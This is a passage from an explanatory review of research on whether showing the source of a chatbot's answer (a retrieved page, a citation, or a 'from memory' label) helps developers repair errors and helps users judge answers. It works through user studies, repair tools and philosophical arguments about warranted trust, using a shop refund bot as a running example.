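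Part of the gain appears to come from the diagnosis. When the small model's diagnosis matched that of a much larger one, the system repaired 22.1 percent of failures, compared with 10.5 percent when it didn't match. The difference also appears within each error type (26.5 and 15.8 percent for reasoning errors, for example), which is some evidence against the alternative explanation that easy failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair. And when the researchers removed the error types and gave every failure the same general repair, the improvement in accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 11.4 to 6.3 percentage points.

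However, almost four in five failures remained, and the system could identify failed answers only because the researchers had the correct ones. A shop would first have to notice that its bot was wrong. Jiao and colleagues also don't list answering from memory as an error type. If an agent ignored a good page and answered from memory, the system would probably classify this as a reasoning error and have the model reason again from the same page. The repeated wrong answers in the ParamMute study suggest that this might often fail, although that study used a different model and didn't try this repair.

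RECTIFY (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) is a tool that sorts failures into 23 kinds, groups similar ones and proposes a change to the system for each group. A human developer can edit, approve or reject the proposal and then rerun the affected questions. In seven cases where the search had returned irrelevant text, reranking improved every answer. In eight cases where the search had found only part of the evidence, retrieving six passages instead of three improved five answers, left two unchanged and made one worse, which is a good reason to rerun questions even when a diagnosis looks right.

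RECTIFY also has no label for answers that came from the model's memory. It would probably label the refund bot's error "underused evidence", which covers both cases where the model relied on its memory instead of the text and cases where it missed the relevant line. Murugaraj and colleagues suggest changing the prompt for such cases but report reruns only for the two retrieval repairs. Their 100 test questions were about fictional companies, so the model had no memorized facts about them that could override the text.

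The tool cuts the number of repair decisions by an estimated 97 percent, because a developer reviews two or three proposals instead of 74 to 89 separate cases. The figure comes from counting cases and proposals. No developers took part, so it isn't evidence that people would repair more answers or finish sooner.

None of these studies compared developers who could see the source of each answer with developers who could not. The RAGGY study observed people without a control group, and the Doctor-RAG experiments, which had controls, did not involve people. Brink and colleagues found that answers from the wrong source are wrong more often, but this doesn't show that a developer who sees a source label will choose a better repair.

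Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of developers the same faulty support bot and showing only one group a label for each answer, such as "from the policy page" or "from memory". They could then measure how many wrong answers each group repaired, how many right answers it broke, and whether its explanations were correct. Some labels should be wrong, as they would be in practice. The group without labels should still be able to read the prompt and ask the question without the supplied documents, because those checks take almost no effort and distinguish most of the refund bot's faults.

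## Does showing the source help users judge an answer?

A customer who reads "You have 30 days to return this" can't rerun the shop bot's prompt as a developer can. The shop could show a link to its policy page, or a note that the answer came from the model's memory. To find out whether that helps, researchers have to keep three outcomes apart:

- *Stated trust* is what people say about an answer or a system, for example on a scale from 1 to 10.
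- *Reliance* is what people do, such as giving the system's answer as their own.
- *Accuracy* is how often their final answer is right.

Trust and appropriate reliance can change in different directions. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinize answers in real conversations, notes that appropriate reliance also depends on whether the advice is accurate. A customer who follows a bot's answer of 30 days relies on it appropriately if the policy does give 30 days, but overrelies on it if the policy gives 14. A display that makes customers trust the bot more could therefore leave them better or worse off.

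### Telling people that an answer came from memory

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closest to testing a source label. They prepared a better and a worse answer to each of 30 questions. For 20 questions, the better answer drew on relevant retrieved passages and the worse one came from the model's memory alone. For the other 10, the worse answer covered only one aspect of the subject. Participants chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing the same pair with explanations. In the second round, the better answers came with their passages or a note about their broad coverage, and the answers from memory came with a warning that they had no traceable origin or no verifiable references.

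Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 of 300 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Each of the three kinds of explanation accounted for 100 comparisons. Links from individual statements to passages produced 27 switches, a list of passages for the whole answer produced 23, and notes about coverage produced 19.

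This is a large change in stated trust, but it comes from only 21 crowd workers. Six of them completed every set of questions and so supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Participants also saw each pair twice, the second time with a warning added to one answer, so they could probably guess which answer the researchers expected them to choose.

A bigger limitation is that the label always matched the quality of the answer. The researchers knew which answers came from memory because they had given the model no passages, and those answers were always worse, so anyone who followed the labels would have been right every time. In ordinary use, though, a model often answers correctly from memory. The study can't show whether people would reject the correct boiling point of water if it came with the same warning, or what they would do if the label were false. A neutral note such as "from memory" might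 also have less effect than a warning that users can't reliably check the claims.

Even with explanations, participants didn't prefer the better answer in 135 comparisons. Their comments suggest this was because some found the worse answer clearer or its advice more practical, and some thought sources were unnecessary for matters of opinion.

A much larger experiment found smaller effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different indicators of confidence or sources, or with no indicator. The indicators slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but this effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The small initial effect is more discouraging than its disappearance, because people who already know whether an answer is right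 don't need an indicator to help them judge it. People were also sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they read the same indicator in different ways. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Some switched between readings during one interview. Users would probably be similarly confused by a label that described an answer as 60 percent context and 40 percent memory, like the scores Islam and colleagues calculate from a model's activations.

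### Do irrelevant citations raise trust?

Most assistants show citations instead of labels. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

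Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random citations raised it by 0.13, both compared with no citations.

The ratings collected by Ding and colleagues suggest that relevant citations raised trust slightly and that random ones raised it less, if at all. The paper concludes that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weak. By a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings, the gain of 0.13 points could easily be chance. The regression also treated the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

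Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they rarely did. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but they checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Trust was lower for checked answers in general, but this doesn't prove that checking reduced it, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check.

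The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so it can't show whether the extra trust was a mistake. If the chatbot was nearly always right, people who rated it 8.17 may have judged it more accurately than those who rated it 7.73.

### Do people follow wrong answers less often?

To test whether sources help users judge an answer, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system. Theta's answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The explanations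 were paragraphs of supporting detail, not accounts of how the system reached its answer.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns apply a simple formula to those figures:

overall accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

Here *a* is the share of questions the system gets right, *R* is users' accuracy when the system is right, and *W* is their accuracy when it is wrong.

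| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Users' accuracy if *a* = 0.5 | Users' accuracy if *a* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When answers had no sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with Theta's right answers by 11 percentage points and with its wrong answers by 4.6. Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right answers by 6.2, although Kim and colleagues don't report that increase as significant by itself. The firm result is that sources affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently.

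The best display depends on how often the system is right. At Theta's accuracy of 50 percent, users did best with sources alone. By the formula, showing both is better once a system is right more than about 57 percent of the time, because people then lose more by doubting right answers than they gain by catching wrong ones. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a better system, which they might not.

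The experiment also shows why stated trust is a poor measure of reliance. When Theta was wrong, showing sources alone made people less likely to follow it, but their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. So the rise in trust that Ding and colleagues measured doesn't conflict with the drop in overreliance here.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, so they caught no errors that way. Overall, participants opened at least one source in 25.8 percent of the cases where they could. One reason may be how assistants display sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI assistants and concluded that current designs often present them as static decorations rather than tools for checking answers.

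Clicking went with better answers, especially when Theta was wrong:

| | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants who opened a source spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes versus 1.08). They chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may arise because careful people were more likely to click. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked still got 63 percent of the questions wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

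Contradictions inside an explanation also helped people spot wrong answers, and people could notice them without opening a source. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with these three answers 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

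### When the source seems to support a wrong answer

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the sources tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. Readers can't catch an error by checking a source that appears to confirm it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to each answer 16 multiple-choice questions, first on their own. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system, with the medical sources it cited. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could change their own answer.

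Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The study didn't include a version of CORA without citations, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sources and how much from seeing another answer.

The physicians' judgement of the sources went with a large difference in what they did:

| Situation | Desirable response | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one seemed to support CORA |
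|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Paying attention to support was sensible. On questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 65.8 percent when they didn't. But following supported answers also led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the support was misleading.

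The bottom row of the table contains only 48 decisions, so its percentages are rough. The researchers also didn't assign the support at random, so a physician may have seen support in the source partly because they already found CORA's answer convincing.

The difference in the sources can explain why this result seems to contradict Kim and colleagues'. Forty-five of their participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. In the 23 cases above, the physicians examined the sources and saw no such conflict. Getting more people to check the sources would help in the first situation but might do harm in the second. For example, a link to the current policy page would show that the shop bot's "30 days" was wrong, but a link to an old copy would seem to confirm it.

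### Do more detailed displays work better?

Since people rarely click, some designers put the evidence on the screen. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel that sat beside a text, showed how many of its claims had support, such as "5/5", and named the sources. Each of 81 participants read three short summaries, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated how factual they were from 0 to 10. Some summaries were true, and the researchers had invented the content of others, including a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

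| Display | Average rating, false text | Average rating, true text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Participants could tell true texts from false ones only when they had the panel, a very large effect of 1.82 standard deviations. But the researchers had set the panel by hand to show strong evidence for every true text and none for any false one, so it came close to telling participants the answer. The result shows that people will believe such a panel, which is useful only if the panel is accurate.

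Zhang and colleagues tested the working version of the panel on 200 AI-generated answers, measuring how well its score separated true answers from false ones on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. The amount of evidence alone scored 0.47. Many pages can support a popular misconception. Combining the evidence with a check on whether the model gave consistent answers raised the score to 0.54, but the consistency check alone did slightly better, at 0.60. If participants had believed this panel as readily as the perfect one, it would often have misled them. The user study was also limited because the only false text anyone saw with the evidence panel was the one about matcha.

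Experts with a real task behaved differently. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA scientists and engineers edited two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration and could question a chatbot about four research papers. One version of the chatbot linked its sentences to passages in the papers, much as commercial systems do. The other, also called PaperTrail, split each answer into separate claims, matched them to claims and evidence in the papers, and listed relevant claims that the answer had left out.

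Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, 3.68 compared with 4.22 on a seven-point scale. They didn't edit the drafts more. The researchers measured reliance by how much of a draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word changes between draft and final text) / (length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing. The averages were 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants' confidence in their work didn't change significantly either, and they found PaperTrail harder to use.

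Time pressure probably explains part of this. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half of the participants mentioned the time limit. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The design may also explain part of it. PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers, but participants were editing a separate draft without annotations. To use what they had learned, they had to find the corresponding weak points in the draft themselves.

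The study also can't show whether lower trust was an improvement, because the researchers didn't count the errors in the final texts. An expert who checked a sound paragraph and left it alone would count as relying completely on the model. A list of omitted claims may also make a good short answer look deficient.

Showing users less evidence may be more useful than showing them more. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using a full document, a few retrieved passages, or an AI-written explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and about as well. They were also quick with the AI explanation, but they accepted too many wrong answers, particularly long ones. Kim and colleagues likewise found that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

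In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) try to make the passage as short as possible. Their tool, BLIP, removes text from a document as long as the same model still gives an equivalent answer, and stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer. One intended use is a journalism project that extracts officers' names from more than 1.5 million pages of police records, where reviewers often read dozens of pages to confirm one answer.

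Eight people tried BLIP on questions about police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated its passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for the search. Without a passage, they typically tried two keyword searches and skimmed about 18 matches. The study didn't measure whether people caught more errors, and eight participants are too few for firm conclusions.

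The participants complained that one passage BLIP returned lacked context. The answer named an officer who had used force, but the passage listed the officer under "use of force details" without making clear whether the officer had used any. If that passage was enough for the model to name the officer, though, showing it may be an advantage, because a reviewer would want to see how weak the evidence could be.

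### Did the displayed sources cause the answers?

Few of these studies showed people a source that the model had used, as opposed to one that merely supported the answer:

| Study | What it measured | What people saw | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łajewska and Balog | Stated trust | Passages, or a warning that there was no traceable origin | The warnings were true, and the better answers were built from retrieved passages |
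| Lin and colleagues | Perceived usefulness | The shortest text BLIP found that reproduced the answer | Enough to produce the answer, but not proven to be what the model used |
| Chanda and colleagues | Reliance and accuracy | Medical sources that CORA had retrieved | The sources could have caused the answer, but nobody tested this |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Stated trust and reliance | Claims in papers that matched the chatbot's claims | The matching took place after the model had answered |
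| Kim and colleagues | Reliance, accuracy and confidence | Three relevant links | None, because ChatGPT wrote the text and Perplexity supplied the links |
| Ding and colleagues | Stated trust | Relevant or random links | None, because the search followed the answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Perceived truth | A panel that the researchers set by hand | None |

BLIP comes closest to showing a contributive source for a particular answer, but like other removal tests it works poorly for facts the model already knows. The shortest sufficient text for the answer "Berlin" would be empty, because the model can give that answer without a source. This problem rarely arises for facts that exist only in a police file.

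Users may assume that a source cited in support of an answer is also what led the model to it. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work with ChatGPT, and nine of them thought its responses showed, at least partly, how it had reached its answers. Two of the nine got that impression from the sources. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". People who read links this way will sometimes be wrong about how the model reached its answer, even if the linked page is accurate and the answer is right.

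To find out whether knowing the true source adds anything, researchers would have to show one group a passage the model used and another group an equally supportive passage it didn't use. None of these experiments did this, so the benefits they found could all come from reading relevant evidence or seeing a warning.

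## Why is a true account of the source not enough to justify trust?

Suppose the shop's bot answers "You have 30 days to return this" and labels the answer "from our refund page". Even if the label is true and that page alone produced the answer, the customer still doesn't know whether the shop will accept a return on day 20, because the page may be out of date. Better methods for finding the source wouldn't help, because knowing where an answer came from doesn't establish that it is right.

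### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objects to treating more trust as a goal in itself. Trust is an attitude people take towards someone, while trustworthiness is a property of the person they trust and, as O'Neill said in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "is what we have to judge." *Trust, Trustworthiness and Transparency* (2017), O'Neill's briefing with the banker James Bardrick, gives the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who took billions of dollars from hundreds of people who trusted him too much. The statistician David Spiegelhalter applied the point to algorithms in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018). By this standard, getting users to give higher trust ratings to answers with sources isn't yet an achievement.

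In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring how much people trust the system, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If people trust a model because of its polished interface, their trust will stay the same when the model gets worse, which shows that it was unwarranted. Trust can be unwarranted even when the model is good, in which case users avoid harm only by luck.

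They also hold that trust in a system is always trust that it will do something in particular, which they call a contract. A source label can warrant trust in one contract and not in another. Suppose someone at the shop replaces the refund page with an outdated copy. The bot starts giving wrong answers, but the label "from our refund page" still appears and is true. A customer who trusted the answers because of the label will trust them just as much as before, so the label doesn't warrant trust that the answers are right. It does warrant trust that the bot answers from the shop's page, because an accurate label would change if the bot began answering from memory.

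### What a perfect label leaves out

The argument can be set out in steps:

1. A true label establishes that a certain page caused the answer.
2. The user wants to know whether the answer is right.
3. A page that caused an answer makes it right only if the page is right, the model read it correctly, and nothing missing from the answer would change it.
4. The label doesn't establish any of these conditions.
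5. The user therefore needs other evidence, from reading the page or from knowing how often such answers are right.

Either of the first two conditions can fail, as with the 1985 handbook and the bot that gave an exchange period as the refund period. In the AttriWiki study, some answers were wrong even when they came from the right source.

Omissions are harder to notice. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answered that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attached citations to "novel" and "the choice", but not to "three months", the only thing the user had asked about. Even if all the citations were faithful, the user learned nothing about where "three months" came from. A refund answer can similarly mislead if it correctly reports the 30-day rule but leaves out the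 next line of the page, which excludes sale items.

Wallat and colleagues argue that users can have justified trust only if citations are faithful to how the model produced its answer. This requirement is reasonable for trust in how the model uses its documents, but it is too strict for trust in the answer itself, which a reliable supporting page can justify however the model produced it. The requirement also makes faithfulness sound closer to sufficient for trust than it is.

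### How far should a label move a user's confidence?

A source label can still be useful evidence. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows users that the model is usually right about one kind of case and usually wrong about another, they can rely on it for the first kind, even though the model hasn't improved. A source label helps to the extent that it also lets users tell the model's better answers from its worse ones.

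The following numbers are invented for illustration. Half of a system's answers come from documents and half from memory. Those from documents are right 90 percent of the time and those from memory 80 percent, so a user without a label should be 85 percent confident. The label names the correct source 85 percent of the time, whichever source it is and whether or not the answer is right. Of the answers labelled "from a document", 85 percent really are and 15 percent came from memory, so the share that are right is:

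0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.885

The label should raise the user's confidence from 85 to 88.5 percent, and a "from memory" label should lower it to 81.5 percent. Even a label that was always correct would move their confidence by only 5 points, to 90 or 80 percent.

When the two sources supply equal numbers of answers, the size of the change is:

change = (2*q* − 1)(*d* − *m*)/2

Here *q* is the label's accuracy, *d* the accuracy of answers from documents and *m* that of answers from memory. The label is worthless if it is right only half the time (*q* = 0.5) or if the two sources are equally accurate (*d* = *m*). With *q* fixed at 0.85, the accuracies make a large difference:

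| Situation | Documents right | Memory right | Confidence without a label | Label "from a document" | Label "from memory" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first example | 90% | 80% | 85% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Equally good sources | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Recent or local facts, good search | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 88.3% | 56.8% |
| Famous, stable facts, poor search | 60% | 90% | 75% | 64.5% | 85.5% |

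In the last row, memory is the better source, so "from a document" is a reason for *less* confidence. A user who assumed the accuracies in the first row would be 88.5 percent confident in answers that are right 64.5 percent of the time. The same bot could fit the third row for questions about refund periods and the last row for questions about the boiling point of water, so the same label should raise users' confidence in one case and lower it in the other.

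The reliability of a label also depends on the mix of sources. If 90 percent of answers come from documents and everything else is as in the first example, about 61 percent of the "from memory" labels are wrong. Document answers are so common that even a small error rate produces more mislabeled ones than there are real memory answers. A "from memory" label then lowers confidence only from 89 to about 86 percent.

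A change in confidence is useful if it changes what someone does. Suppose a check takes one minute and always catches an error. The check is worth making if the chance of an error times the minutes it would waste is more than one. Without a label, the chance of an error is 15%, so a check is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 6.7 minutes (1/0.15). In the first example, this threshold rises to 8.7 minutes for answers labelled "from a document" and falls to 5.4 for those labelled "from memory". The label changes the decision only for errors that would waste between 5.4 and 8.7 minutes. With recent or local facts, that range widens to 2.3 to 8.5 minutes.

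Users of a real system don't know *d*, *m* or *q*. Someone has to measure all three, on questions like the ones users ask, before users can judge from a label how far to trust an answer. Source labels let us measure accuracy separately for each group of answers, but they can't replace that measurement.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The calculation treats the label as a clue about how likely an answer is to be right. But a user can also open a named document, and this may be its main value. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with an AI system's advice, to understand why explanations so rarely help a person and a system do better together than either does alone. They theorize that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice.

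Fok and Weld's table of results has 29 entries. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the system's advice, and in all five the person and system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the last three they did, but people also did so when given only the system's answer and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The match between explanations that allowed checking and better joint performance is impressive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed checking, after the results had been published.

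In one of the five successes, the system draws a path out of a maze. A person may need a long time to find out whether the maze has a way out, but can quickly follow the drawn path. In another example, from Fok and Weld, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence with his birthplace in a trusted biography, so a reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. By contrast, a system might call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The highlights may accurately show what influenced the system, but a reader who looks only at them will accept a wrong answer.

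The line "Refunds within 14 days of purchase" may settle a customer's question, or an exception further down the page may reverse the answer. If a page fails to support an answer, the answer may still be right, just as a maze may still have a way out when one path through it is broken.

Fok and Weld vary the maze example by giving it three exits and asking which is nearest. They predict that showing only the path to the recommended exit won't help much, while showing the shortest path to each exit will. They haven't tested this prediction, but it fits questions on which sources disagree. Showing a reader one drug trial that supports an answer is like showing only one path, because the reader needs to see the other trials to judge the answer.

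On this theory, whether an explanation is faithful matters little for a single decision. People often reach an answer quickly and justify it afterwards, and the justification still helps if it is easy to check. Likewise, a citation the model chose after reaching its answer would be enough if the cited page is sound. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations can, over time, help people learn what a system is good at, and can help developers find faults.

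An answer from memory is harder to check because it has no source to open. If, in the first example, checking a linked page takes one minute, then checking an answer labelled "from a document" is worthwhile when an error would waste more than 8.7 minutes. If finding a suitable page from scratch takes five minutes, the threshold for an answer labelled "from memory" is 5/0.185, or about 27 minutes. When an error would waste between 9 and 27 minutes, a sensible user would check the document answers, which are more likely to be right, and leave the answers from memory unchecked. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, and a bare "from memory" label leaves users without that help.

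After answering from memory, a system could search for a page and label it, for example, "answered from memory; this page was found afterwards". The user could then check the answer without mistaking the page for its cause. The system should look for pages that disagree with the answer as well as pages that agree.

### Other grounds for trust

If trust should follow reliability, its obvious basis is a record of how often the system has been right. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), the philosopher Scott Robbins compares two ways to find out whether a child has cleaned her room. A parent can go and look, or can believe her because she has told the truth about it many times before, and neither requires knowing how she arrived at her answer.

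Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey a developed version of this view, computational reliabilism. It holds that people can justifiably believe a system's outputs if the process behind them is reliable, even if nobody can see inside it. Evidence of reliability includes technical tests, sound scientific practice in building the system, and scrutiny by other experts. Supporters also argue against relying on explanations. If one program explains another, users need a reason to trust the explaining program, and a third program that explains the second would need one too. Source labels face the same regress until someone measures how often they are right, which is the kind of evidence reliabilists already ask for.

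Philosophers disagree about whether a good record is enough for trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that the kinds of trust appropriate towards AI don't require explainability, though other kinds may. Ning Fan replied that opacity disqualifies a system from being trusted, and Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defended Baron. Baron's side looks stronger for factual answers, since people have good reason to rely on a thermometer with a long record of accurate readings even if they don't know how it works.

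A system's track record supports trust only in conditions similar to those in which it was tested. Jacovi and colleagues make this a requirement for what they call extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's behaviour. The test questions have to resemble the ones users will ask, and the world mustn't have changed too much since the test. If a shop changes its refund policy but its bot keeps answering from memory, the bot's good record on earlier refund questions gives users little reason to trust its answers now.

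*Calibrated confidence* is more specific to each answer. A system is calibrated if, among the answers it rates 80 percent likely to be right, about 80 percent are. Jacovi and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities can separate a model's stronger cases from its weaker ones, as the source label did in the numerical example, and they might do it better than the label. If a score split the same answers into two halves, one right 95 percent of the time and the other 75 percent, it would shift a user's confidence by 10 points, compared with 3.5 for the label. A score would also work for answers from memory. But calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another, and the users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted percentages in several different ways.

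Checking an answer independently gives the most direct evidence about it but takes the most effort. O'Neill warns that publishing information isn't enough, because people without the time or knowledge often can't find it, understand it or assess it. For example, a link to a forty-page policy makes the information available but is of little use to someone standing at a returns desk.

Accountability changes what happens when an answer is wrong. If the shop honours whatever its bot promises, a customer loses little by believing "30 days" and has little reason to check. The shop pays for errors, so it has a reason to prevent them. This is a reason to trust the shop more than the answer, and it has limits. Moffatt had to take Air Canada to a tribunal and waited more than a year for the money, and compensation may come too late if the wrong answer is about a drug dose.

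### What averages can't settle

Defenders of explanation reply that a system's accuracy on average doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. Durán and Pozzi raise this problem for reliabilism with the example of a medical system that is usually right but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable, even though its diagnosis of this patient is wrong.

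This is true, but it applies to source labels too. The 88.5 percent figure for answers labelled "from a document" is also an average, over a narrower group. The contents of the source do bear on the individual case. A doctor who opens the cited guideline may find that it covers only adults or predates a new test, which she couldn't learn from any accuracy figure. So the defenders are right that users need more than averages, provided the explanation leads users to something they can examine.

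Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also argues that a model's accuracy doesn't reliably lead to good decisions, because people respond to it only weakly. In one experiment he describes, participants who believed a model was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time, and those who believed it was 60 percent accurate agreed 75 percent of the time. In another, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when the advice differed.

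These results count against using accuracy figures to guide users, but they don't show that explanations work better. Buijsman concedes that common kinds of explanation have brought little or no improvement, and he relies partly on a few studies in which explanations made the advice easier to check. Fok and Weld agree with him on that point. He also concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better outcomes, there is no outcome-based argument against using it.

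His other argument concerns people who want to contest a decision. Suppose the shop refuses a refund because its bot decided the return was too late. If the shop says only that its system is right 95 percent of the time, the customer has nothing specific to dispute. If it names the page behind the decision, the customer can reply that the page came into force after the purchase, or that it covers only sale items. Cheon (2025) likewise holds that explanations serve the warranted trust of people affected by decisions, as well as the people who make them.

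A true account of the cause may still not be what the customer needs. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explanations of opaque models describe causes, and that users who take them for reasons may rely on them too much. *Justifiability and AI* distinguishes the reasons that lead someone to a decision from the reasons that make it right, and defends trusting systems whose decisions people can justify, even if nobody can explain how the systems reached them. "The model read last year's page" explains the refusal without justifying it, because the customer's right to a refund depends on the policy in force on the day of purchase. But someone has to find out which text the model used to stop the bot from giving the next customer the same wrong answer.
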